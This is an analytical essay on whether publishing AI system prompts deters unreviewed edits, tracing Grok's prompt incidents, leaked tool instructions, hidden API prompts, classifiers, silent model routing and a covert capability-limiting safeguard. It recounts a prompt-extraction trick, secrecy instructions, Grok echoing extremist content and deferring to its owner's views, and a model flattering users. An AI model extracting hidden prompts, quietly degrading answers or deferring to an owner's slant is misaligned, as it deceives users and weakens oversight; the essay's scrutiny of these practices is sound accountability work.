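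However, xAI ran the experiments itself, and outsiders could not repeat them because they had no copy of the full prompt. Blaming retired code was also less embarrassing for xAI than blaming a deliberate edit made two days after Musk, its owner, had boasted of improvements. On July 9 Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which fits the company's account fairly well. On July 12 he blamed the model's training, writing that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

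The programmer Ian Bicking doubted that any prompt could explain so much, because a tweak to the system prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism. Even if the edit unlocked the behavior, he argued, xAI must have been laxer about safety to begin with. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. Both can be right because a reply depends on the prompt and the model's weights, but published prompts can help outsiders examine only the prompt.

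xAI had called the May edit unauthorized. Its explanation for July was an engineering mistake, and it did not blame a rogue employee. But that raises a question about the review it had promised in May. Either the new checks did not extend to the code that assembles the prompt, or they covered the code and failed to catch the problem. The promised monitoring team does not come out of it well either. The update went live at about 11 PM, and xAI says it observed bad responses on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately, yet the fault lasted 16 hours, until roughly 3 PM. One would expect a team on duty around the clock to stop a bot from praising Hitler sooner than that. It is possible that the team did not exist yet.

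xAI said that it had removed the old code and restructured the system. According to LatestLY, an Indian news site, it also promised to publish the bot's new prompt on GitHub. At some point that month the published text told Grok never to "parrot the crap from context", which looks like a repair for exactly this fault. xAI deleted that sentence on July 15, along with the one that allowed vulgarity.

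### Grok 4 and a disputed refusal

xAI launched Grok 4 on the night of July 9, with the scandal still going on. Within a day users had found that the model sometimes searched X for Musk's posts when they asked for its opinion on a controversial subject. For a question about Israel and the Palestinians, Willison could watch it run a search restricted to Musk's account.

This time xAI explained the fault mostly in public. By July 13, it had acknowledged the problem in the published prompt itself and mentioned there that a fix to the model was on the way (The Decoder, 2025). In a fuller account on July 15, xAI said that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that, as xAI's product, it should find out what xAI or Musk had said and align with that. A second fault had a similar origin. Grok has no surname, so when people asked for one, it searched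 the internet and found the viral jokes about MechaHitler.

Willison (2025), in *We spotted a couple of issues with Grok 4 recently*, linked to the commits that addressed each fault. One contained the line about independent analysis that Neumann and colleagues reproduce. The other changed a separate file to tell Grok that it could not trust outside sources on the web or X about its own identity, behavior or preferences, and should avoid searching in such cases. Willison also noticed that xAI later added "even when asked" to this instruction.

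Publication worked better in this episode than in any other in xAI's record. The company described what had gone wrong, pointed to its fixes, and left a public record that let outsiders trace a later three-word change. This episode was also the easiest to be open about. By xAI's account, both behaviors came from the model's own reasoning, so the company had no embarrassing instruction to disclose, and the published edits made xAI look responsible.

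That same week, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard passed on a report that xAI had started hiding a prompt. An anonymous user had asked for the system prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, a slower and more powerful version for subscribers paying $300 a month, and it had replied "Unable to show system prompt". When the user asked whether it had explicit instructions not to reveal the prompt, it answered yes. If the report was true, xAI had sharply reversed its position, since Babuschkin had written in February that "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason".

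Willison repeated the report, then added two updates that weakened it. Another user got part of a prompt out of Grok 4 Heavy by asking it to replace the brackets around certain tags, so the refusals might have come from a display bug that garbled any answer containing those tags. But Heavy might also have searched the web, found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt and presented that instead. Willison concluded that nobody could tell for sure. The model's own "yes" is weak evidence because Grok had contradicted itself in May.

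Willison's criticism of the repository was better founded. The blamed lines were missing because a person had to remember to copy each new prompt to GitHub, a manual process he called "clearly not adequate for the job". He suggested that the repository should update automatically whenever xAI deployed a prompt. Nobody would then have to remember to copy prompts, but xAI would still decide which files to include. One example is the prompts for Grok's personas, which included a romantic anime girl, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website was leaking these instructions. Through this security lapse, people learned that one prompt directed its character to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

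### Rerunning old versions

xAI's dated prompts let reporters compare how Grok would have answered the same question before and after an edit, a use xAI had not advertised. For an analysis in September 2025, reporters at The New York Times asked Grok, through its API, 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, they attached the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, which effectively recreated earlier versions of the bot.

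According to a summary of the results by FlowingData (2025), a site about statistics and graphics, xAI's updates had by July 11 moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. Musk had been promising to make Grok less "woke", so the leftward shift suggests that the edits did not reliably produce the changes he wanted.

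Testing the bot with a prompt attached gives much stronger evidence than a reader's opinion of a diff, because it measures the prompt's effect on the bot's answers. But it has the same weakness as the repository, since reporters can only test prompts they have. In its statement, xAI quoted fragments of the instructions it blamed for Grok's behavior on July 8, but it never published them in full, so nobody outside the company can recreate the version of the bot that ran that day.

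### The repository in 2026

xAI made fewer commits after the summer. It had made at least three in one week of July, but a copy of its GitHub page from late October 2025 or soon after lists the last update to the prompts as September 2, at least seven weeks earlier. The page also lists 46 open issues (comments or complaints from the public) and 25 open pull requests (edits that people propose to the files). In May, xAI had invited feedback on every change. It's unclear how many of the suggestions were serious, but the size of the backlog indicates that xAI was leaving many of them unanswered.

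The updates stopped after December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. In late May 2026 SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks open-source projects, listed the last commit as six months old and rated the maintainers' responsiveness as "Inactive", though its summary still described the repository as actively updated. Grok itself kept changing. By April 2026 an unofficial collection called *System Prompts Leaks* had a prompt for Grok 4.2, which it described as xAI's latest model. Readers who wanted the current instructions had to go back to leaks, as they do for companies that never published their prompts.

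The repository was in this state in December 2025, when people discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women to make them appear undressed and post the results on X in reply to the women themselves. *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability* (DiResta and Szóka, 2026) cites an estimate that requests reached 6,700 an hour. The nonprofit AI Forensics judged that about 2% of the images it examined showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

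On January 7, *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster* (Salvaggio, 2026) pointed to the thirteenth line of Grok's published prompt, which told the model that the words "teenage" or "girl" in an image request did not necessarily imply that the person was underage. Salvaggio argued that this could lead Grok to treat its rules against child abuse material as irrelevant to some requests, and that singling out those words might even draw the model toward them. He did not test either effect, and he assumed that the published prompt was the one in use. The line might have had a more innocent purpose, such as preventing refusals when someone says "girl" about an adult. But Salvaggio's broader claim was that xAI had made choices about what Grok would produce, at a time when the company was putting the responsibility on its users. The line is good evidence for that claim because it comes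 from xAI's own published instructions, whatever its effect on any particular image.

xAI's next actions left no trace in the repository. DiResta and Szóka recount that Musk first threatened users who made illegal content, and that the company then restricted image generation on X to paying customers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator opened a formal investigation. Two weeks into the controversy, Grok's operators announced "technological measures" to prevent sexualized images of women and children, though some users reported that they could still make them. There were no commits in January, so the line about teenagers must have stayed in the published files. Outsiders cannot tell from the repository whether xAI also left the line in the deployed prompt, during an international scandal about the same subject, or removed it without telling anyone. DiResta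 and Szóka credit foreign regulators and sustained public outrage with forcing Musk to act, and they don't mention the published prompt.

In July 2026 the company turned to publication again after another embarrassment. By then xAI was part of SpaceX and had a programming assistant called Grok Build. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that a security researcher found that the tool was uploading users' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage, including passwords and keys that the users had deleted long before. In one test, the tool sent 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. It uploaded repositories even for users who had turned off the setting that let the company use their data to improve its models.

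Musk promised on July 14 to delete the uploaded data, and the company then released Grok Build's source code on GitHub, including its prompts, saying that this would let anyone help make the tool reliable. The release contained more than 840,000 lines of code and was far more substantial than the one in May 2025. Readers soon found that the upload function was still in the code but disabled, and that the company could in theory switch it back on without updating the program on users' machines. They also found that the main system prompt contained no request for secrecy. However, the prompts for Grok Build's sub-agents, the helper models to which it hands parts of a task, include an instruction not to reveal them to the user.

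## Does publishing prompts deter or expose unreviewed edits?

Publication can deter an unreviewed edit only if it makes discovery likely enough that the risk outweighs what the editor hopes to gain. The chance of discovery depends heavily on the kind of edit and on how it reaches the public record, although AI Futures Project treats discovery as certain.

### The chance of discovery

Let *b* be the chance that people catch an edit from the product's behavior alone, *a* the chance that the edit enters the public record, and *r* the chance that a reader notices it there. An edit escapes only if users miss it in the behavior and readers also miss it in the record. If those two events are independent, the chance that somebody catches the edit is

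*p* = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *a* × *r*) = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *a* × *r*.

Publication adds the last term, which can't exceed 1 − *b*, so publishing does little to expose an edit that people would have caught anyway. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Blatant edit (*b* = 0.95) | Subtle edit (*b* = 0.1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No public record | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Staff copy prompts by hand (*a* = 0.5, *r* = 0.5) | 0.96 | 0.33 |
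| The editor can skip publication (*a* = 0) | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Software publishes every edit (*a* = 1, *r* = 0.5) | 0.98 | 0.55 |

A few words can make a prompt edit much easier to notice. According to Grok's replies, the May 2025 instruction was to present "white genocide" as real "even if the query is unrelated". DeepLearning.AI's article *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* warns that Grok's statements about this are not reliable. If the quotation is accurate, that clause is probably why answers about baseball mentioned South Africa. Without it, the edit might have slanted only answers to questions about South Africa, and it could have lasted for months.

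Deterrence also depends on what the editor stands to lose. An employee who would gain *G* from an edit and lose *L* if caught should hold back when *p*, the chance of being caught, is greater than *G*/*L*. If the loss would be four times the gain, the threshold is 0.25. The subtle edit is then worth the risk when there is no public record (*p* = 0.10) but not when there is a hand-copied one (*p* = 0.33), unless the same employee decides what gets copied.

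The formula overstates the effect of publication in one respect, because it treats the two kinds of detection as independent. People often open a prompt because the product has done something odd. In January 2026, Salvaggio wrote about the line on teenagers in Grok's prompt. The image scandal was already under way by then, and the line had probably been public for at least seven weeks. For a subtle edit, *r* may be nearer 0.1 than 0.5. In that case *p* is only 0.19 even with automatic publication, and the employee in the example goes ahead.

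Readers must also be able to recognize a bad instruction. One that protects Elon Musk by name is easy to spot, but it is much harder to object to the one AI Futures Project quotes from Google's Gemini, which asked for different genders and ethnicities in pictures of people so that all groups were represented equally. With that instruction, Gemini produced racially diverse Vikings and Nazi soldiers in 2024, which few readers would have predicted from the text. They might, however, have questioned its last sentence, which told the model not to reveal the guidelines. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on such instructions and found contradictory claims about what they can achieve. It warns that regulators who rely on the text may get a "false sense of control".

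### The formula applied to Grok

In February 2025 the edit was fairly subtle, but Grok would recite its prompt to anyone who asked, so *a* was in effect close to 1, and a few curious users read the prompt. In May, *b* was close to 1, but *a* was 0 because xAI had no repository yet. For the "politically incorrect" line of July 6, *a* and *r* were both about 1, since xAI published the line and reporters wrote about it within two days. For the faulty update of July 7, *b* was again close to 1, but *a* was 0 because the revived instructions never reached the repository. The formula doesn't apply to Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions, since by xAI's account no edit caused it.

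By the time of the image scandal, *a* had fallen to 0 for Grok's chat prompts. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that they were last updated on November 18, 2025, slightly earlier than the Future of Life Institute's date. xAI was still using GitHub for other projects, and updated the code for X's feed and for Grok Build on September 10. Meanwhile, the number of open issues on the prompts had risen from 46 to 66.

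People are known to have exposed only one unreviewed edit by reading Grok's prompt, and that edit was made in February, three months before xAI published its prompts. The July 6 line was also exposed, in a sense, but nobody has shown that it lacked approval. A diff shows the new wording but not whether anyone approved it. Outsiders learned that the employee behind the February edit hadn't asked anyone for approval only because Igor Babuschkin told them.

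### Rogue employees, careless teams and owners

The deterrence argument works best for a rogue employee, who acts alone and could lose their job, but it's less clear that xAI has had many of those. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, used the phrase "rogue employee" for the person who made the February edit, but Babuschkin described someone who thought the change "would help". A person who means well doesn't expect punishment and so has no reason to consider whether they'll be caught. Publication might still have helped a little, since people are more likely to consult a colleague about a line that strangers will read the next morning.

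The May edit looks more deliberate, as somebody made it at 3:15 a.m. and bypassed a review process. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, noted that this was the second time a lone individual was blamed, and called for audit trails. An internal log of who changed what would serve that purpose better than a public prompt, which can show that a line was added but not who added it.

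xAI says nobody meant to revive the old instructions on July 7, so the prospect of publication could not have deterred the change. Publication could only have helped people diagnose the problem. A record generated from the running system could have shown retired lines reappearing at about 11 PM, which might have been as useful to xAI's own staff as to outsiders.

If the owner wants an edit, even certain discovery may not prevent or reverse it. When xAI published its July instructions, people complained about them on GitHub, according to eWeek. xAI soon deleted the "politically incorrect" line, but the one about biased media was still there when eWeek wrote. The New York Times analysis found that Grok's answers had become increasingly conservative since May, with one exception, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. Just after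 the antisemitic posts, an update moved the answers sharply to the left, but that shift was gone days later, which suggests that the company's restraint was brief. xAI was publishing its prompts during this period, so publication let reporters measure the edits but did not stop them.

An owner who does mind the publicity can avoid the prompt altogether, and AI Futures Project concedes that a patient company with a careful plan could train the bias into the model instead. Outsiders can sometimes tell that something other than the prompt has changed. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a user who remarks that Grok's public prompts "haven't changed" and guesses that its new slant comes from the software that fetches documents for it. That reasoning is sensible, but it depends on the public repository being accurate, and xAI was updating the repository by hand.

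### Publishing by hand or automatically

When staff copy prompts to a public page by hand, the edits most likely to be missing are the unreviewed ones, which matter most here. A rogue employee has no reason to copy the change across, and a careless team doesn't know there is anything to copy. A company could publish 95% of its edits this way and still have *a* = 0 for every unreviewed one, so its overall publishing record is weak evidence that an unreviewed edit would be published.

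Copying by hand also makes dates unreliable. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction on Tuesday, July 8, but the commit is dated July 9. The gap may only reflect different time zones, or the repository may have lagged behind the bot by some hours, which is a long time in an incident that lasted 16 hours.

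Under automatic publication, which Willison recommended to xAI, the software that sends a new prompt to the company's servers also writes it to the public repository. An employee who wanted to hide an edit would also have to tamper with the publishing software, which would require more access and probably leave more evidence inside the company. For a subtle edit, automatic publication alone raises *p* from 0.33 to 0.55 in the table.

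OpenAI's Codex comes close to this arrangement. Its prompt is part of the program that users install, so the instruction about goblins became public without anyone having to remember to publish it. Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*, which reproduces an Ars Technica report, indicates that the instruction had been public for about a week when the press covered it. It appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions. The press found it fairly quickly, but a ban on goblins makes an unusually good headline, and a dull sentence that tilted the tool toward one company's products might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

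Even so, a system that copied only Grok's main prompt file would have missed the instructions revived on July 7, which came from separate software. The publishing software needs to cover every source that can add instructions to the prompt, and a company with a list of those sources would have been less likely to make xAI's mistake.

### Stopping an edit before it goes live

Even perfect publication reveals an edit only when it goes live or afterward, whereas a second person's approval comes before. Somebody got around xAI's review process in May 2025, so it matters whether software enforces that approval or employees are just expected to get it. If the deployment system blocks any prompt that a second person hasn't approved, a rogue employee needs either an accomplice or a way to break the system.

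Review before release is probably a better protection against a rogue employee than a public log. Even if both catch nine bad edits in ten, review stops those nine before they reach users, while the log exposes them only after some users have received the altered answers. The log also depends on volunteers to read it.

Approval does less to prevent careless edits, since two people can misjudge a sentence as easily as one. Anthropic spent weeks testing its length limit for Claude Code, and the limit still did damage. MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong*, written for engineers who run AI systems, recommends treating a prompt like a new model by releasing it gradually and using measurements to decide when to withdraw it. It also warns that user feedback is too noisy to rely on alone and should be checked against safety tests and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system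 misbehave. If the July 7 update had first reached 1% of Grok's replies, the bot might still have praised Hitler, but far less often, and xAI could have stopped it before it affected most users.

Approval and gradual release offer little protection from an owner, who employs the reviewers and chooses the measurements. The best reason to publish prompts, even at a company with excellent internal controls, is that outside readers don't work for the owner. The owner can still end publication, as xAI in effect did when it let its repository lapse.

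The two approaches would also work better together. Each entry in a public log could state when a second person approved the change, without naming them. Readers could then distinguish an edit that nobody had approved from a bad idea that went through the proper process, which they cannot do from a diff alone. They would have to trust the company's entry, but a false entry would be a specific lie that an employee could report.

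### What restaurant grades suggest

Research on other kinds of disclosure gives some idea of when disclosure changes conduct. Los Angeles introduced letter grades for restaurant hygiene in 1998, and an influential 2003 study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that grading cut hospitalizations for foodborne illness by 20%. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reexamined the question with more data and found that the result did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway. The same method also showed an "effect" in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

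Jin and Leslie's *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply* (2019) defended the original conclusion. They wrote that hospitalizations in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California, but that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not significant. They suggested that grading in Los Angeles might also have improved restaurants in neighboring counties. That is possible, but the outbreak explains the neighbors' decline without a spillover, and the reanalysis seems more convincing.

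A later experiment bears more directly on *r*. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and Yelp to post restaurant hygiene scores on Yelp, where customers were already looking. Posting the scores reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. Adding an alert for only the worst restaurants reduced intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive a second one. The city already had this information, and making it hard to miss changed the restaurants' conduct. Few people who use Claude will ever open Anthropic's archive, so Willison's automatic feed of prompt changes may do more to deter unreviewed edits than publishing more prompt text would.

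Disclosure can also lose its value over time. Ho's earlier article *Fudging the Nudge* examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found flaws in how grading worked. The Transparency Policy Project's summary of the article mentions grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Those grades came from government inspectors, whereas AI developers write their own prompts and choose which to publish, so they have more room to make the record look good.

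### Too few cases to measure

In the restaurant dispute, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader point out that a handful of outbreaks caused the vast majority of hospitalizations, so a short study can easily find an effect that isn't there. When they corrected for this, their tests were too weak to detect even a substantial effect. The evidence on prompts is even more limited. It consists of a few incidents, mostly at one company, whereas the hospital records cover a whole state.

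xAI blamed two incidents on unauthorized edits in the three months before it began publishing and, in the later incidents described here, none. This is mildly encouraging, but the company promised new internal checks in the same statement as the repository, so nobody can say which of them deserves the credit. It could also be luck. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such edits would otherwise happen at random about twice a year. xAI updated its repository for roughly six months, in which one would expect one incident on average. The chance of seeing none is e⁻¹, or about 37%, even if publication had no effect at all.

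Comparing companies doesn't help much either. The two companies that publish their prompts, Anthropic and xAI, are not a random sample, since xAI began publishing because of its incidents. Developers that keep their prompts secret may have had unreviewed edits that nobody caught. If publishing works, more unreviewed edits should come to light, so a company that publishes could look worse than one that doesn't.

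Readers also may not notice when a company stops publishing its prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) described xAI as regularly releasing the full text of its prompts. By GitHub's date, the updates stopped that same month. Outsiders can't easily tell an abandoned repository from one whose prompts haven't needed changes.

Edits that publishing deters leave no public trace, but some might leave evidence inside a company, such as a proposed change that its author withdrew or a second reviewer rejected. If developers counted such changes before and after they began publishing, they would have better evidence about deterrence than outsiders can collect.

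## What does a published prompt leave out?

A company could publish every edit to its main prompt within seconds and still change its product in ways that the prompt doesn't show. It could change other instructions that the same model reads. It could also change the classifiers, the routing, the model weights or the software that runs the model, where there may be no instruction text to publish.

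### Instructions outside the main prompt

When Anthropic published its Claude 4 prompts in May 2025, it left out the descriptions of Claude's tools, which leaked within days. Willison, working from a copy in a public collection of leaks, counted 6,471 tokens of instructions for the search tool alone. These covered when to search and how much, from no searches for settled facts to more than five tool calls for complex questions, and repeatedly prohibited Claude from reproducing copyrighted text.

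One of the leaked rules was "Never reproduce or quote song lyrics in ANY form", even if the lyrics turned up in search results. In an example, a parent asks for the first verse of "Let It Go" for a daughter's birthday party, and Claude declines and offers an original poem about an ice princess. If the leak is genuine, Anthropic had a lyrics rule at least 15 months before one appeared in the published prompt for Fable 5.1, and anyone who dated the policy from the published diff would have placed it too late. The earlier date weakens the theory that the music publishers' lawsuit prompted the rule, though the suit may still explain why Anthropic added so much detail or extended the ban to chats without web search.

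In another unpublished line, Anthropic told Claude never to "apologize or admit to any copyright infringement even if accused by the user", on the grounds that Claude is not a lawyer. The line concerned the company's legal exposure, and the public learned of it from a leak. Anthropic later published its instructions on how Opus 5 should discuss the company's dealings with the US government, a subject that is no more sensitive.

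The gap was still there in September 2026. Willison got Fable 5.1 to describe its unpublished rules for ending an abusive chat. By the model's account, these rules were one of several conditional blocks, with others covering memory, past chats, web search and citations, and creating files. The published prompt for Fable 5 had told Claude to give an abusive person a single warning before ending the chat, but Fable 5.1 described making several attempts to redirect the conversation before the warning. Anthropic may have softened the rule, or the longer version may have been in an unpublished block all along. The only evidence is the model's own account, and readers have no official text to check it against.

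Sometimes a feature consists entirely of a conditional block. In July 2025 OpenAI introduced a study mode that turns ChatGPT into a tutor, and said that it ran on custom instructions written with teachers. In *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, Willison describes getting the model to print them. Several attempts produced the same text, so it is probably authentic. The instructions tell ChatGPT to find out the student's grade level, to guide with hints and questions, and not to answer homework questions outright. If OpenAI deleted that last rule, schools would have a very different product under the same name, and a record of ChatGPT's main prompt would not show the change.

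Software can also insert instructions after a conversation has begun. Willison found that Codex's goal command relies mainly on two prompts, one for continuing and one for when the budget runs out. The software injects them at the end of a turn, so they don't appear in the opening prompt. In a closed product, a company could add a reminder after the twentieth message, or after a message about medicine, and someone comparing only the opening prompts would see no difference.

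Programmers who use a model through an API write the system prompt themselves, so they might expect the company to add no text of its own. That seemed to be roughly true of Anthropic's API. When Willison asked Opus 4 through the API which model it was, it identified itself as Claude but could not give a version, which the system prompt in the apps would have supplied.

In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API without giving it a system prompt, and it answered correctly. A model can't learn today's date from training, so some unseen text must have supplied it. He then added a prompt of his own telling the model to speak French, and it gave the right date in French. His prompt had evidently added to the hidden text without replacing it.

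Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what appeared to be the hidden text. Besides the date, it set a default "oververbosity" of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, which the model was to ignore if the programmer asked for a different length. Willison could not confirm the wording, but when he asked the model about the setting, its answer was about 3 out of 10. There is therefore good evidence that a hidden prompt exists, but weaker evidence of exactly what it contains. Raising the 3 to a 5 would presumably lengthen the answers of many applications built on GPT-5, even if their programmers had not changed the prompts they wrote and tested.

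### How classifiers change a reply

The system prompt stays the same whether or not a classifier declines a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, the programmer's software gets back a normal response when a request is declined, not an error, with "refusal" as the stated reason for stopping. A label usually gives the policy area, such as cybersecurity, biology or the development of competing AI models. In Anthropic's sample, the request contained 412 tokens and the reply contained none. A classifier can also stop an answer partway through, in which case Anthropic tells programmers to discard the text already received.

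Users can trigger a classifier without typing anything suspicious. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. Anthropic also uses what it calls account trust signals to refine its safeguards, so two people who send the same message may get different treatment.

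A large change of this kind came in August 2026. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 in June with a broad classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. It chose this approach because it judged that Fable 5 could give real help to somebody developing a biological weapon, and because a broad classifier took less time to build than a precise one. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow harmless uses, asked experts for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

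After the classifier update, Fable 5 could help people interpret lab results or understand symptoms, though it still handed over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Few system prompt edits change what users can get from a product that much, and this change didn't require editing the prompt. Anthropic recorded it anyway, in an announcement dated August 7 and in a note on its Fable help page that dates the update to August 6. Outsiders know roughly how big the change was and have some examples, but they don't have the old and new rules, so they can't do for the classifier what Willison does for the prompts.

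OpenAI's classifiers can affect people who have done nothing to trigger them. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily cut off API access to its strongest models for cybersecurity when suspicious activity passes a threshold. It may cut off a customer's entire organization if the customer's application does not give each user a separate identifier. For some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI also warns that a series of risky requests can lead to additional checks on every request from that account for a while, whatever the subject. Users whose assistant slows down because of these checks could not learn the reason from the system prompt.

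### The safeguard that users were not supposed to notice

Users can see the blocks described so far, but in June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 with one they could not see. A classifier screened for requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to build the systems that train them or how to design specialized chips. When it flagged a request, Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well, without telling the user. Anthropic's other new safeguards for Fable 5 switched to another model and told the user.

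The original system card, which Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes at length, listed three possible methods:

- **Prompt modification** changes the instruction text for that request.
- **Steering vectors** push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it runs.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** changes the model's behavior by training only a small number of weights.

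So one classifier could alter the prompt, the internal calculations or the weights for only the requests it flagged. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Users probably could not have detected this from the product's behavior. A researcher who got poor advice on a training system would probably have blamed the model or the question.

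People found out about the hidden safeguard because Anthropic had disclosed it in a paragraph of a 319-page document. Criticism began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it came from safety experts who usually side with the company as well as from its critics. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Within about two days, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible and to pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8, as it does with those about cybersecurity.

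Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe one they can see (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). If each attempt produces a notice, an attacker can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and raise fewer false alarms. This is a real advantage, and the company told Goldman that users might now see more wrongly flagged requests. But secrecy also meant that honest users could not recognize a false alarm or complain about it, and they could not rule out the safeguard as the cause of any bad answer about AI development.

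Anthropic has since replaced the disclosure itself. Its *System Card* (2026) now describes the visible safeguard, and a changelog at the front, dated June 11, lists the replacement and the removal of a related footnote. That is more than many companies would record, but readers who want the original paragraph have to get it from people like Willison who quoted it at the time.

### Routing: who answered the question?

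In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that the app sometimes ignored their choice of model. According to Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, this happened when conversations became emotionally or legally sensitive. Threads about it spread on Reddit, and paying subscribers were particularly angry. One objected to "silent overrides, secret safety routers and a model picker that's now basically UI theater". Users could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it was happening.

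Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces that OpenAI had started testing a safety router. The router could move a sensitive conversation to a reasoning model or to a GPT-5 model designed to handle such conversations with extra care. It worked message by message, and any switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

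OpenAI had mentioned the idea beforehand, and it had a good reason to want a more careful model talking to people in distress. The weakness was that it told users which model was answering only if they asked. Because the router chose a model for each message, a user would have had to ask after every reply, and somebody in a crisis is unlikely to think of that. A published prompt would not have helped, because the router could send a message to a different model without any change to either model's instructions.

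Rerouting on safety grounds continued with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Its system card lists "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model" among the defenses against hackers. On February 12 a subscriber complained on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in *Ask HN* (2026), that Codex had become slower that afternoon and felt different. The subscriber wrote that they had turned on the tool's logs, which showed that a model labeled "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" had produced the reply, and that it later happened again even though they had verified their account with OpenAI for cybersecurity work.

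This is one person's log, and it does not show why the switch happened. A safety reroute is the most likely explanation, given what the system card discloses. The log is still much better evidence than a feeling that the model has got worse. The subscriber had it only because Codex runs on the user's own machine and can record the server's responses. People using ChatGPT in a browser had no equivalent log to turn on.

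OpenAI was more open about GPT-5.6. Its help page describes a message telling Codex users that their request needs additional safety checks, with the option of retrying on Luna, a faster and less capable model. The company promises that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". The promise covers only this control, so it leaves OpenAI free to reroute messages in other ways.

Anthropic's current arrangement is clearer to users. When a question goes from Opus 5 to an older model, Anthropic shows a notice and labels the answer with the older model's name. The conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead and they can edit the message. Anthropic's help page describes these steps and explains what each kind of classifier does, including that attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning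 get no substitute answer.

On the API, programmers who have set up a fallback get a marker where one model hands over to another. After that, the software may send later requests in the conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. Anthropic says those replies have no handover marker but still name the model that answered. Programmers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model, but Anthropic does not publish the full routing for each model in the API's list of models. Programmers can therefore find out which model answered each request but can't easily compare last month's routing policy with this month's.

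### Retrained weights

The prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 show how little a prompt determines on its own. Willison found that they differed only in the lines identifying the model and one stray full stop. Anthropic offered Opus 4 for complex challenges and Sonnet 4 for everyday use, but the difference in ability came from the weights.

An instruction in a published prompt can fail to have the effect its author wanted. After Anthropic dropped the instruction to quote every premise of a classic puzzle, Willison tried a modified riddle on Sonnet 4, in which a surgeon who is explicitly the boy's father says he can't operate on his son. Sonnet 4 concluded that the boy must have two fathers. Willison then put the old instruction back, and the model still got the riddle wrong without further prodding. He did not run the same test on Claude 3.7, so perhaps the instruction had never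 worked on this riddle. In either case, nobody could have predicted the result from the instruction's text.

When a company retrains a model without changing the prompt, the product may behave quite differently even though the published prompt is the same, as with the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. A company may also change the prompt to keep behavior the same. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic found that the new model did worse than its predecessor in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with this by updating the prompt for its apps, and said it was working on a proper fix in training. A reader who saw only the new instructions might have thought Claude was becoming more careful about self-harm, when Anthropic was mostly trying to restore the earlier behavior.

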